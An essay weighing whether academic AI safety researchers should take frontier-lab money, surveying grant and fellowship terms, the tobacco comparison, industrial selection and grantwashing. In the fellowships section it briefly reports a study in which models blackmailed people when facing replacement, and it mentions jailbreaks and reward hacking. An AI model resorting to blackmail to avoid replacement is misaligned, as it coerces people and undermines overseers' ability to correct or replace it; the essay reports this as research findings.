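# Whether academic AI safety researchers should accept funding from frontier labs

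## What the companies fund and on what terms

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, also fund outside research on AI safety, which studies how AI systems fail or cause harm and what might prevent it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide this support through grants to professors, fellowships for students and other researchers, and free computing or free use of their models. People disagree about whether academics should accept it, since the companies that pay are often the ones whose models need examining.

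Professors usually face this question when a company issues a call for proposals. A grant may pay for a doctoral student and the computing the student needs, but it also makes the research group dependent, for a year or two, on a company whose products the group may have reason to criticise. A doctoral student who applies for a company fellowship faces the same choice with less money at stake, though the company may well be a future employer.

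Researchers who accept company funding have a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, in this case the funding, risks influencing their professional judgement. The term describes a researcher's position, though people often hear it as an accusation. A researcher who holds company grants for an entire career has a conflict of interest throughout, even if the funding never affects a result. How serious the risk is depends a good deal on what the company may ask for and what it can take away.

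### Forms of support

The loosest arrangement is the unrestricted gift, money that a company gives to a university group without contractual deliverables or rights for itself. According to Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), a philanthropy's call for proposals, a gift needs only a simple letter and generally involves less reporting, whereas a grant requires an agreement signed by both parties, with clauses on intellectual property, governing law and indemnification (who pays if someone sues). The donor of an unrestricted gift has no right to a report or to see the draft, but it does choose the recipient and can choose a different one the next year.

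A sponsored research agreement is a contract that ties funding to a defined project and may give the funder reports, early access to results or other rights. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* place fairly mild conditions on project funding. Grantees may spend the money only on the approved project and must disclose related research and any other funding for it, but they keep the intellectual property in their proposals. A contract at least puts the funder's control in writing, so a university's lawyers can review it and object.

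Fellowships pay individuals, and the company influences them less through contract terms than through the mentor it assigns and the chance of a job afterwards. In-kind support is non-cash help, such as computing time, free use of a company's models, or special access to them. A group can use this support only with the company that gave it, and the company can usually cut it off.

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

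In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research on how to keep AI systems far more capable than people under human control. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic groups, nonprofits and individual researchers. The grants were to be spent over one or two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a University of Technology Sydney notice to its staff. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no previous work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

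The announcement first described a weakness in current training, which relies on people to judge a model's output. People cannot reliably tell whether a million lines of very complicated code written by a model are safe to run. OpenAI listed three directions of particular interest. Weak-to-strong generalization is the study of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model and predict how it will behave. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, with an "AI lie detector" as the hoped-for application. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. OpenAI also gave a longer list of other topics, including honesty, resistance to adversarial attack, and whether the reasoning a model writes out is faithful to the reasoning it uses.

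It is hard to establish how much of the $10 million came from OpenAI. The company announced the programme "in partnership with" Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, but did not say how much each contributed. In *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the OpenAI staff behind the programme, thanked Schmidt for the support. Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, attributes "a portion" to Schmidt. The only figure comes from a commenter on Yadav's Effective Altruism Forum post, who put the share from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, at half or more. If that is right, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million, but an unofficial comment is weak evidence.

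OpenAI's announcement page has no list of winners either, so the evidence of who won has to come from recipients. The University of Virginia's engineering school credits a Fast Grant with supporting a project by the AI researcher Yu Meng. In the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), one author thanks Stanford Data Science and an OpenAI Superalignment grant. These two cases confirm that money reached universities, but not how much did or which of the listed directions were favored.

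The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) recounts that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team behind the grants in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Applications had closed on 18 February. On the published timetable, successful applicants had by then known of their awards for about two months and had a year or more of work ahead of them. Their payments may well have continued, but anyone who had applied partly for contact with the team was left with a funder that had just disbanded it.

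### OpenAI's grants on mental health and teenagers

Two later rounds concern people who use chatbots now. OpenAI opened the first in December 2025, offering up to $2 million in total for work on AI and mental health. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) asked for deliverables such as datasets, evaluations and scoring rubrics, or for insights that could inform OpenAI's own safety work and the wider field. One of its examples was research on slang that automatic classifiers miss when people talk about their mental health, which a company running such classifiers could use directly. A panel of internal researchers and experts chose among more than 1,000 applications, and the budget would have covered twenty grants of $100,000 each.

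The second round is larger and has much more detailed terms. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) committed $5 million in September 2026 to research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. The for-profit OpenAI Group PBC, rather than the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, pays for and administers the grants. A university may take no more than 10% of a grant for overhead. A panel of "internal experts and advisors" reviews the proposals, and the company was to notify the winners by 13 November.

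One of OpenAI's review criteria is independence and credibility, which it defines as a project's ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour the makers of AI products. Applicants must also disclose their financial relationships, including industry funding. But another criterion rewards work that "complements OpenAI's internal research agenda", and OpenAI may give preference to research involving ChatGPT. That preference could be innocent, since a study of teenagers and chatbots that left out ChatGPT would miss a great deal. It also means that OpenAI is choosing who will study its own product, and the call offers those researchers no ChatGPT usage data. Critics use the word "grantwashing" for small research grants that improve a company's image while it withholds the data and money needed for real answers.

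Grantees must send OpenAI an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings "where appropriate", and later a final report on methods, results, limitations and, where the evidence supports them, recommendations. For many projects the update will be due only weeks or a few months after the start, and studies of minors need ethics review before they can recruit anyone, so some grantees will have little to report by then. OpenAI strongly encourages grantees to publish but does not require it, so a researcher could meet every published obligation by reporting an unwelcome result only to OpenAI. The call does not give OpenAI the power to stop a paper, but it does not rule this out either, since winners may have to sign a grant agreement or similar document whose text the call does not include.

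### Fellowships at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for external researchers, engineers and practitioners, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from the company, and can work remotely or from a shared office in Berkeley. In return, OpenAI expects a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows get credits for the company's API, which lets software call its models, but no access to internal systems. They can therefore test how a released model behaves, but cannot directly check how the company trained it or what the company left out of its own tests.

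The Next Web reported that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after the *New Yorker* published an investigation into the company's dissolution of its safety teams. By then OpenAI had also disbanded two other teams, one that worked on readiness for advanced AI and one called Mission Alignment. The timing is only weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the article, because a fellowship with dates, an office and an application form takes more than a few hours to arrange.

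Anthropic's Fellows Program is larger. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and applicants need neither a doctorate nor earlier publications. Fellows work for four months and receive a stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor. The projects follow Anthropic's overall research priorities.

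Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and some of it reflects badly on the industry. One project tested 16 models from several companies in simulated corporate settings and found that they resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Anthropic also benefits from the research. A fellow's method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's models. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work at Anthropic full-time, which is an attraction for people who want a career in safety research but means that a university may lose a researcher who takes a fellowship.

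### Google's awards and doctoral fellowships

Google comes closest to the unrestricted gift, with some qualifications. Its academic research awards go to professors who respond to a call on a set theme. Google announced that the 2025 round supported 56 projects led by 84 researchers in 12 countries. One category was AI for privacy, safety and security, but a copy of the call at Granted AI, a grants directory, shows that "safety" there meant using frontier models to improve digital safety, privacy and security, much of which is separate from the safety of the models themselves. Google's *Application Companion* for 2026 limits the round to quantum computing, so this year's awards do not cover AI safety. Opportunity Desk (2026), a listings site, gives the current maximum as $100,000, with more for exceptional proposals.

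Google tells applicants on its general programme page that awards made as gifts carry no legal requirements once the company has selected a project. Applicants' stated plans for sharing code and data are only intentions, so recipients are free to publish nothing. Awards that require a particular Google product or method are stricter, and recipients must release the software, models or other intellectual property as open source unless a separate agreement provides otherwise.

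Google exercises control over the gifts when it selects recipients. Reviewers score proposals partly on fit with Google Research's interests and with the company's AI principles, and Google's application terms give it sole discretion over recipients and amounts. Although the gifts are called "unrestricted", the terms also place obligations on the university. It must license its application materials to Google for evaluation and announcements, give up legal claims connected with those materials, and indemnify the company against certain lawsuits, including some over use of the support. It must also declare that it knows of no relationship that could create a conflict of interest in connection with the application. None of these conditions restricts what a professor may find or publish.

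Doctoral students can seek a Google PhD Fellowship only if their university nominates them. Google says the programme pays $85,000 a year for up to two years in the United States and Canada. For its own students, Boston University lists $70,000 towards tuition and fees, $15,000 for living expenses, travel and equipment, and a mentor from Google. OpenAI's Superalignment fellowship, by comparison, had put $75,000 into the stipend alone. Google pays the money to the university and claims no intellectual property unless the student also takes an internship at Google. Eligible topics include the safety of AI systems. Students who already hold a comparable industry award, such as one from a rival company, are ineligible, but government and nonprofit money does not count against them.

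### Credits and model access

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify), supports safety research with credits and model access but no cash. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) promised up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, its service for training existing models further. The suggested topics include safeguards that survive later tampering, filters for hazardous training data, and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The company's *Safety Research Grants* application page asks for a one-page summary and offers model access and support for up to six months, with scheduled check-ins.

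The topics suit a company that had just released open-weight models and needed to show that releasing them is safe. They are also real problems, and the company welcomes negative or impossibility results on whether safeguards can persist. Credits cannot pay a student's rent, and they encourage researchers to build their experiments around Tinker. They probably also cost the company less than their face value, since it is giving away its own service.

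Smaller programs cover ordinary model use. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits, which are valid for a year and only for publicly available models. Recipients remain subject to the company's usage policies and its policy on sharing and publication. The usage policies can matter for safety work, because testing whether a model will help with something dangerous looks a lot like asking for that help. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* includes an entry for people who think their research got their account banned; they can appeal to OpenAI. Anthropic also offers free credits for safety and alignment research, but no access to nonpublic or experimental models.

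Credits can also bring obligations unrelated to research. Anthropic (2026) requires scientists who receive credits through a separate programme to take part in its surveys and interviews. They must also let the company use their names and photographs in advertising, worldwide and in perpetuity, except where the law forbids it. These rules do not apply to Anthropic's credits for safety research.

### The terms side by side

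The table lists the terms that the companies publish in their calls and programme pages. "Not stated" means that the main text does not mention the term, though a separate terms page or a signed agreement may cover it.

| Programme | Amount | Who selects | What the company receives | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants (2023–24) | $100,000–$2 million; student fellowships of $150,000 | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated |
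| OpenAI, mental health (2025–26) | Up to $2 million in total | Internal researchers and experts | Deliverables or insights that can inform its safety work | Not stated |
| OpenAI, teen development (2026) | Up to $1 million each, $5 million in total | Internal experts and advisors | Interim update and final report | Encouraged, not required |
| OpenAI, Safety Fellowship (2026–27) | Stipend and computing; sums not stated | OpenAI | A substantial output, such as a paper or dataset | Not stated |
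| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | OpenAI | Not stated | Company's sharing and publication policy applies |
| Anthropic, Fellows Program | Stipend plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Not stated | Work on its own research priorities | Public output is the aim |
| Google, academic research awards | Up to $100,000 in 2026, more in exceptional cases | Google | For gifts, no legal requirements after selection | None for gifts; other awards normally require open-source release |
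| Google, PhD Fellowship (US and Canada) | $85,000 a year for up to two years | Google, from university nominees | No intellectual property unless the student interns there | Not stated |
| Thinking Machines Lab, safety grants (2026) | Up to $50,000 in credits | The company | Scheduled check-ins | Not stated |

Where the terms identify who chooses the recipients, the company does, although universities first narrow the pool of candidates for Google's doctoral fellowships. Companies can also support researchers through a shared fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI pledged roughly £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, which also has public and philanthropic backers.

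## The case for refusing the money

Critics of company funding argue that a company can change what a whole field finds, or how the public interprets those findings, even if every researcher it pays remains honest. They rarely accuse their colleagues of faking results. If they are right, professors cannot answer the objection just by being confident that they would resist pressure.

### The tobacco comparison

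*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares how cigarette makers once funded universities with how large technology companies fund them now. Its list of 14 technology companies includes Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

In 1954, after the popular press reported studies linking smoking to lung cancer, the cigarette makers placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health experts. They also set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave hundreds of millions of dollars to university scientists. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's health effects. Much of that research was good, but the companies still benefited from it. In a 1990 liability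 trial in Mississippi, the jury saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla find four aims in this history: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions and events, to steer scientists' choice of questions, and to find sympathetic academics who would speak for the industry. They draw a parallel to each aim in the technology industry. Technology companies sponsor the main machine learning conferences, and a former Google employee described using a professor to influence policy. Some of the parallels are loose. According to leaked documents, Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", but Abdalla and Abdalla can only suggest that companies may vet university grants in a similar way.

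Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge limits to their analogy between technology and tobacco companies. Lawsuits exposed internal documents that revealed the tobacco companies' motives. Nobody has comparable documents from the technology companies, so they make no claim about intent. They also accept that most people think the technology companies have done more good than harm. They chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because colleagues who read early drafts had insisted that peer review was enough protection. Medicine had peer review too. The New Statesman reported that academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial".

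### How many professors have taken company money

Abdalla and Abdalla also went through the websites and CVs of research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from a company on their list. They counted a professor as working on AI ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020. They could not find enough information on many professors, so the last column of the table shows the lowest and highest possible shares, assuming that none or all of those professors had taken company money.

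| Professors | Funding known | Company-funded | Share of known | Funding unknown | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 | 77 | 52% | 118 | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 83 | 48 | 58% | 52 | 36–74% |
| With an AI ethics paper | 33 | 19 | 58% | 16 | 39–71% |

If past jobs, internships and support during graduate study also count, the share of professors with a financial tie rises to 84% among those with known histories and 97% among those who have written an ethics paper.

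Company money was clearly common in these departments. But the share of professors who had received it was the same among those with an ethics paper as among AI professors in general, so the count is not evidence that companies targeted ethicists. The count covers whole careers, so one small award from fifteen years earlier counts as much as a current grant. All four departments are among the richest and best connected in the field. Google was the most frequent funder, with 44 professors, and OpenAI was not in the top six. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded, so they did not measure the effect of the money.

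They recommend requiring financial independence for people who study how the companies' technology affects society, rather than a general boycott. They think company money is probably more acceptable for technical problems. AI safety includes both kinds of research, and many safety researchers do both. Developing a new training method is technical work, while testing whether a released chatbot endangers its users is research on a product's effect on society.

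### Industrial selection

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can shift a field's findings without any dishonesty. In this process, called industrial selection, the company funds researchers whose methods or topics already suit it, and the findings shift even though none of those researchers changes what they do. The idea comes from *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), which illustrates it with a medical disaster.

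Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so researchers such as Joel Morganroth judged a drug by whether it made the heartbeat regular, which takes days or weeks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged it by whether patients survived, which takes years and costs far more. Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth, who then published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Testing for a regular heartbeat became the default even among scientists without company grants. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs increased them, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

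Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him. Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, also began with company funding. He then identified potentially deadly side effects and started to test the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

Company funding can make chatbots look safer to anyone who goes by the share of papers reporting harm, even if no researcher changes a method or a conclusion. Suppose that 100 research groups study whether chatbots give dangerous advice, and each publishes one paper. Fifty groups test long conversations and report harm in 20 of their papers, while the other fifty test single questions and report it in 5, so 25% of all papers report harm. Now a company funds the single-question groups, and each publishes three papers instead of one. They still find harm at the same rate, so they report it in 15 of their 150 papers.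 The total is now 35 out of 200, or 17.5%.

The example leaves open which method is better. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) stresses that industrial selection does not require anyone to use a bad method. If single questions were the more accurate test, the company would have improved the literature by accident. A careful reviewer could also undo the shift by sorting the papers by method, but that becomes harder over time. Three quarters of the papers now come from single-question groups, so if new researchers train with groups in proportion to the groups' output, three quarters of them will learn to test single questions.

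Holman and Bruner included this inheritance of methods in a computer simulation. They wanted to rule out the possibility that funding had unconsciously swayed the researchers, so they gave their 20 simulated scientists beliefs that money could not affect. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Each scientist chooses between a drug that works 45% of the time and no treatment, which works 50% of the time. The scientist runs 50 to 100 trials per round of whichever option currently seems better.
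2. Scientists update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. Methods differ at random, so the drug looks better in some scientists' trials than in others'. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.
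4. Now and then a scientist leaves. The replacement copies the method of one of the others, with a probability proportional to that scientist's output.

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, even modest company funding made the group of scientists significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made this worse. The effect depended on scientists using different methods, since otherwise the company had nobody to select. Adding a public agency that funded the most productive scientists increased the bias, because the agency was rewarding output that the company had paid for. The agency helped only if it ignored company-financed trials when deciding whom to fund. The simulation shows that this mechanism can work, but not how often it does.

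Frontier labs can select in this way, since Google and OpenAI both favour proposals that fit their own research interests. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a web page of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, says the companies prefer topics that suit their strengths, such as scalable oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities, and largely neglect alignment theory and robustness to attack. The fund is arguing for its own kind of grants, and its criticism is partly wrong, because OpenAI's 2023 call listed resistance to adversarial attack among its topics.

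Industrial selection is also an awkward argument for refusing money one group at a time. If the long-conversation groups in the example turn down company grants on principle and the single-question groups accept them, the share of papers reporting harm falls to 17.5% without the company selecting anyone. Refusal helps only if the groups whose methods suit the company refuse too. Mohamed Abdalla told the New Statesman that unless everyone acts, whoever acts first is the most likely to suffer, and suggested a central body to manage the companies' money.

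### Distraction research

A company can also select research by topic. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes research that is accurate and often good but misleads people by drawing attention from a product to another cause of the same harm. Coca-Cola funded research on exercise, which does affect weight, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, which does damage the lungs.

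O'Connor and Freeborn use probability theory to show that distraction can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you have a cold and a 50% chance that the pollen count is high, and either could make you sneeze. When you start sneezing, the probability of a cold rises to about 65% in their example. If you then learn that the pollen count is high, it falls again, because pollen already accounts for the sneezing. In the same way, a person who knows that obesity is rising and reads a great deal about inactivity has reason to blame soft drinks less. Each step of the reasoning is sound, but the reader has seen far more evidence about one cause than about the other.

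Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that company-backed studies of how to stop social media users from sharing false posts draw attention away from the design of the platform. This concern applies less to AI safety, because most safety research examines the product itself. A company could still prefer studies of vulnerable or careless users to studies of how it trains its chatbot. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar (2026) suggests that companies may fund work on AI as a threat to human existence because it makes the technology look enormously powerful. That is speculation, and such research also gives governments a reason to restrict the companies.

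### Grantwashing

Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, object that a company can give too little. They were responding to mental health grants that OpenAI announced a week after its lawyers denied that the company was to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI offered between $5,000 and $100,000 per project. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum.

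Good research on mental health harms needs large samples, access to patients and support for participants at risk, so Matias and Epps expect cheaper studies to be inconclusive. Inconclusive studies can still help a company that wants to avoid liability, because they make the science look unsettled. OpenAI also withheld its records of how people use its products, which Matias and Epps think would help most. They compare OpenAI with Meta, which in 2019 gave grants of $50,000 to six scientists studying safety and well-being on Instagram. According to a court ruling in Washington, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing their own researchers to amend their work to limit the company's liability.

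The argument about the size of grants is weaker than it was in 2025. The maximum grant in OpenAI's later round on teenagers is well above the institute's median, as was the maximum Superalignment grant. Some useful projects, such as the study of slang, are also cheap. The argument about data still applies to the round on teenagers.

Matias and Epps have also found in their own projects that grieving families who blame a technology company for a death refuse to talk to any scientist who takes its money, though they do not say how many families refused. A funded scientist therefore loses these interviews even if the money never biases a result. Funded scientists will also face questions about their integrity when they testify in court or advise lawmakers. Few technical safety researchers interview bereaved families, but many hope that governments will listen to their advice.

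Matias and Epps want AI companies to commit 3% to 5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. They credit the idea to Alondra Nelson, who took it from the Human Genome Project. The project's leaders set aside that share for research on the ethical, legal and social consequences of genetics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put Meta's 2024 spending on research and development at $43.8 billion, and 3% to 5% of that would be about $1.3 billion to $2.2 billion. This would still be company money, which Matias and Epps reject when it is a small sum on the company's terms.

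### Dependence on access and jobs

Researchers who will need something from a company have a reason not to offend it. Abdalla and Abdalla give an example from the University of Toronto, where Imperial Tobacco regularly funded the law faculty's annual conference but stopped after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

Companies can withdraw data as easily as money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to track what spread on its platforms. X ended affordable data access for academics and told some of them to delete the data they already held or pay $42,000 a month. Even collaborations can leave the company in charge. When Meta worked with academics to study the 2020 US election, every experimental design needed its approval, and the project's independent observer called the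 result "independence by permission".

AI safety researchers face the same risk, because companies build most of the models they study. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry's share of notable AI models had reached 90% by 2024. A group that has built two years of experiments on free credits or special access to one company's model cannot easily move those experiments elsewhere.

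Turning down a grant removes only part of this dependence. A group that pays for its own use of a closed model can still lose its account. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies guard as trade secrets, and they want laws to force companies to give that access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they do not want an absolute firewall between universities and industry, partly because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get.

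Students may also hope to work for the company that pays for their fellowship, as many of Anthropic's past fellows went on to do. Such a student may avoid a topic that would embarrass the company, even if nobody there asks, and a supervisor who wants the student to do well may agree. This is an inference from incentives. Students without company funding apply for the same jobs, so refusing a fellowship does not remove the temptation.

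### Whether other funders are any different

Governments and charities also choose whom to fund, and they can also stop. Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from AI companies, makes this reply. The Mellon Foundation, a charity that dominates US humanities funding, decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants, and academics have reported twisting their projects to fit. Kumar adds that philosophers build careers on criticizing AI, so a few company-funded enthusiasts make the field less one-sided.

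Kumar was responding to *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender 2026), which asked philosophy journals to require authors to disclose their ties to industry. In the discussion below the article, O'Connor argued that industry differs from other influences because companies often enter academia to protect a dangerous product. A charity may have strong views, but it does not sell the product under study, so it loses no revenue if a study finds harm. Callender replied to Kumar that biased work can do damage even when it is a small part of the literature. Public and nonprofit money paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, but tobacco companies still cast doubt on it.

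Some charitable money comes from people with a stake in AI companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a supposedly independent UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should support. A researcher who turns to a foundation to avoid company influence therefore has to check where the foundation's money comes from and what its donors own.

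Callender asks only for transparency in the case of AI, and would cut ties altogether only in special cases such as tobacco and public health. Kumar finds this hard to reconcile with the comparison to tobacco that O'Connor and Callender themselves draw, because nobody would be satisfied if scientists working for Philip Morris merely disclosed it. The comparison supports refusal only to the extent that the products are alike. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and decades of industry-funded research did not change that, whereas researchers who take money from frontier labs usually believe their work can make the product safer.

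## The case for accepting the money, and on what conditions

Defenders of company funding start by arguing that money for safety research is scarce. The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), drew more than 800 applications in its first round. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. If UK AISI had turned that money down, it would have had to find another funder or support about 12 fewer projects, given the average award of £450,000.

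Other funders are hard to find. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. UK AISI had planned to open a second funding round in the summer of 2026, but a similar programme is now unlikely that year, according to the fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*. Researchers who expect AI to match human abilities within two or three years see little point in waiting for public money.

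The shortage also affects studies of people who use AI. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what kept them from doing such studies. The two highest-rated barriers were lack of time, which averaged 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and lack of funding, which averaged 2.3. One interviewee had fully planned a $300,000 study but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. Company money could therefore help studies of users the most, and these are also the studies in which researchers are most likely to judge a company's product.

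### What refusal would leave to the companies

Some research needs chips and access to models as well as money. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that university computer science "is not structured to support that". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models.

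The field's need for frontier access is a better argument for accepting access than for accepting cash. Few safety studies involve training a frontier model from scratch, and most of the companies' programmes offer money, or credits for models that anyone can pay to use. OpenAI's safety fellows get no access to internal systems. A professor who takes a grant because the field needs frontier access should check that the grant includes it.

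OpenAI argues that frontier labs are best placed to do research that depends on frontier models and a great deal of computing, while outsiders should explore theory and other ideas that may not fit any company's plans. That division of labour may be efficient, but if everyone kept to it, the companies would be the main testers of their own best models.

University researchers have a large advantage over company staff because they don't need a communications department's approval to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Researchers had little reason to start a project they doubted would pass this review. University grantees avoid such review unless their grant agreement imposes something similar. If academics turn down lab funding, more of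 what the public knows about the labs' models will have gone through company review.

This is probably the best argument for taking the money, and there is some evidence that paid outsiders publish unwelcome results. Anthropic's fellowship produced the blackmail study, although the results also embarrassed Anthropic's rivals. The argument is weaker for professors who have other funding, because they can refuse a company's grant and still test its chatbot.

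Defenders also argue that it is fair for a company that creates a risk to pay for studying it. Even Matias and Epps, who are among the sharpest critics of OpenAI's grants, agree. But this principle covers only who should pay. A levy whose proceeds are distributed by a public agency would satisfy it at least as well as grants awarded by the company.

### Whether the tobacco comparison fails

Frontier labs ask for proposals that assume AI may be dangerous, as OpenAI's Superalignment call did. OpenAI also wants outside research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working. The tobacco industry's research council, by contrast, rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and no cigarette maker in 1954 was inviting scientists to assume that its product could kill people.

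Transformer accepts that the industries differ but is no less critical of the AI companies. Their leaders warn of catastrophe, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before someone worse does, which Transformer calls "safety-washing". On this view, grantees' work helps a company look like the right one to handle the danger, so the company doesn't need them to deny that the danger exists.

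Alignment research also helps to sell the product, since customers do not want a system that ignores their instructions. The UK government launched The Alignment Project with the promise of AI "that can be deployed with confidence", and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* offers venture capital for commercial alignment work alongside the grants. There is nothing wrong with profiting from safety work, as car makers do from better brakes, but a company's willingness to pay for alignment research is weak evidence that it would pay for research that reduces its sales.

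Another worry is that the money favours technical fixes over regulation or a halt. The fund's two main research questions are how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Both presuppose that someone will build the systems, and a study of how governments might enforce a halt would answer neither. Company money is not solely to blame for that, because a government institute runs the fund. Some projects also go beyond technical fixes. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to give policymakers, as well as developers, tools for governing AI.

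Labs can also admit a danger of AI in general more easily than a danger of the model they are selling. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Research money from tobacco companies also did not become acceptable once they stopped denying the harm. In 2017 the World Health Organization refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris funded. The tobacco comparison is therefore weak for research on how to control future systems, but much stronger for tests of a chatbot that people already use.

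### Money that comes through charities

Researchers who refuse company grants often apply to charities instead, but some of the charities' money comes from the same industry. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is the largest charity in the field. By Transformer's count, it has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI.

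*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that want AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to the post, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures".

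METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has a useful test in its conflict-of-interest policy. Staff are to write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suspects that the ties on the map would fail this test. Bak-Coleman does not identify an evaluation in the post that came out wrong because of them, and says the concern is as much about whether the public can trust the evaluators as about actual influence.

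Bak-Coleman anticipates the charities' reply that some donors have moved their stakes in AI companies into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold their shares. A donor who has given a stake away no longer gets richer when the company does, which removes the personal motive. But a charity that still holds the shares has more to give away when their price rises, so the institutional motive remains.

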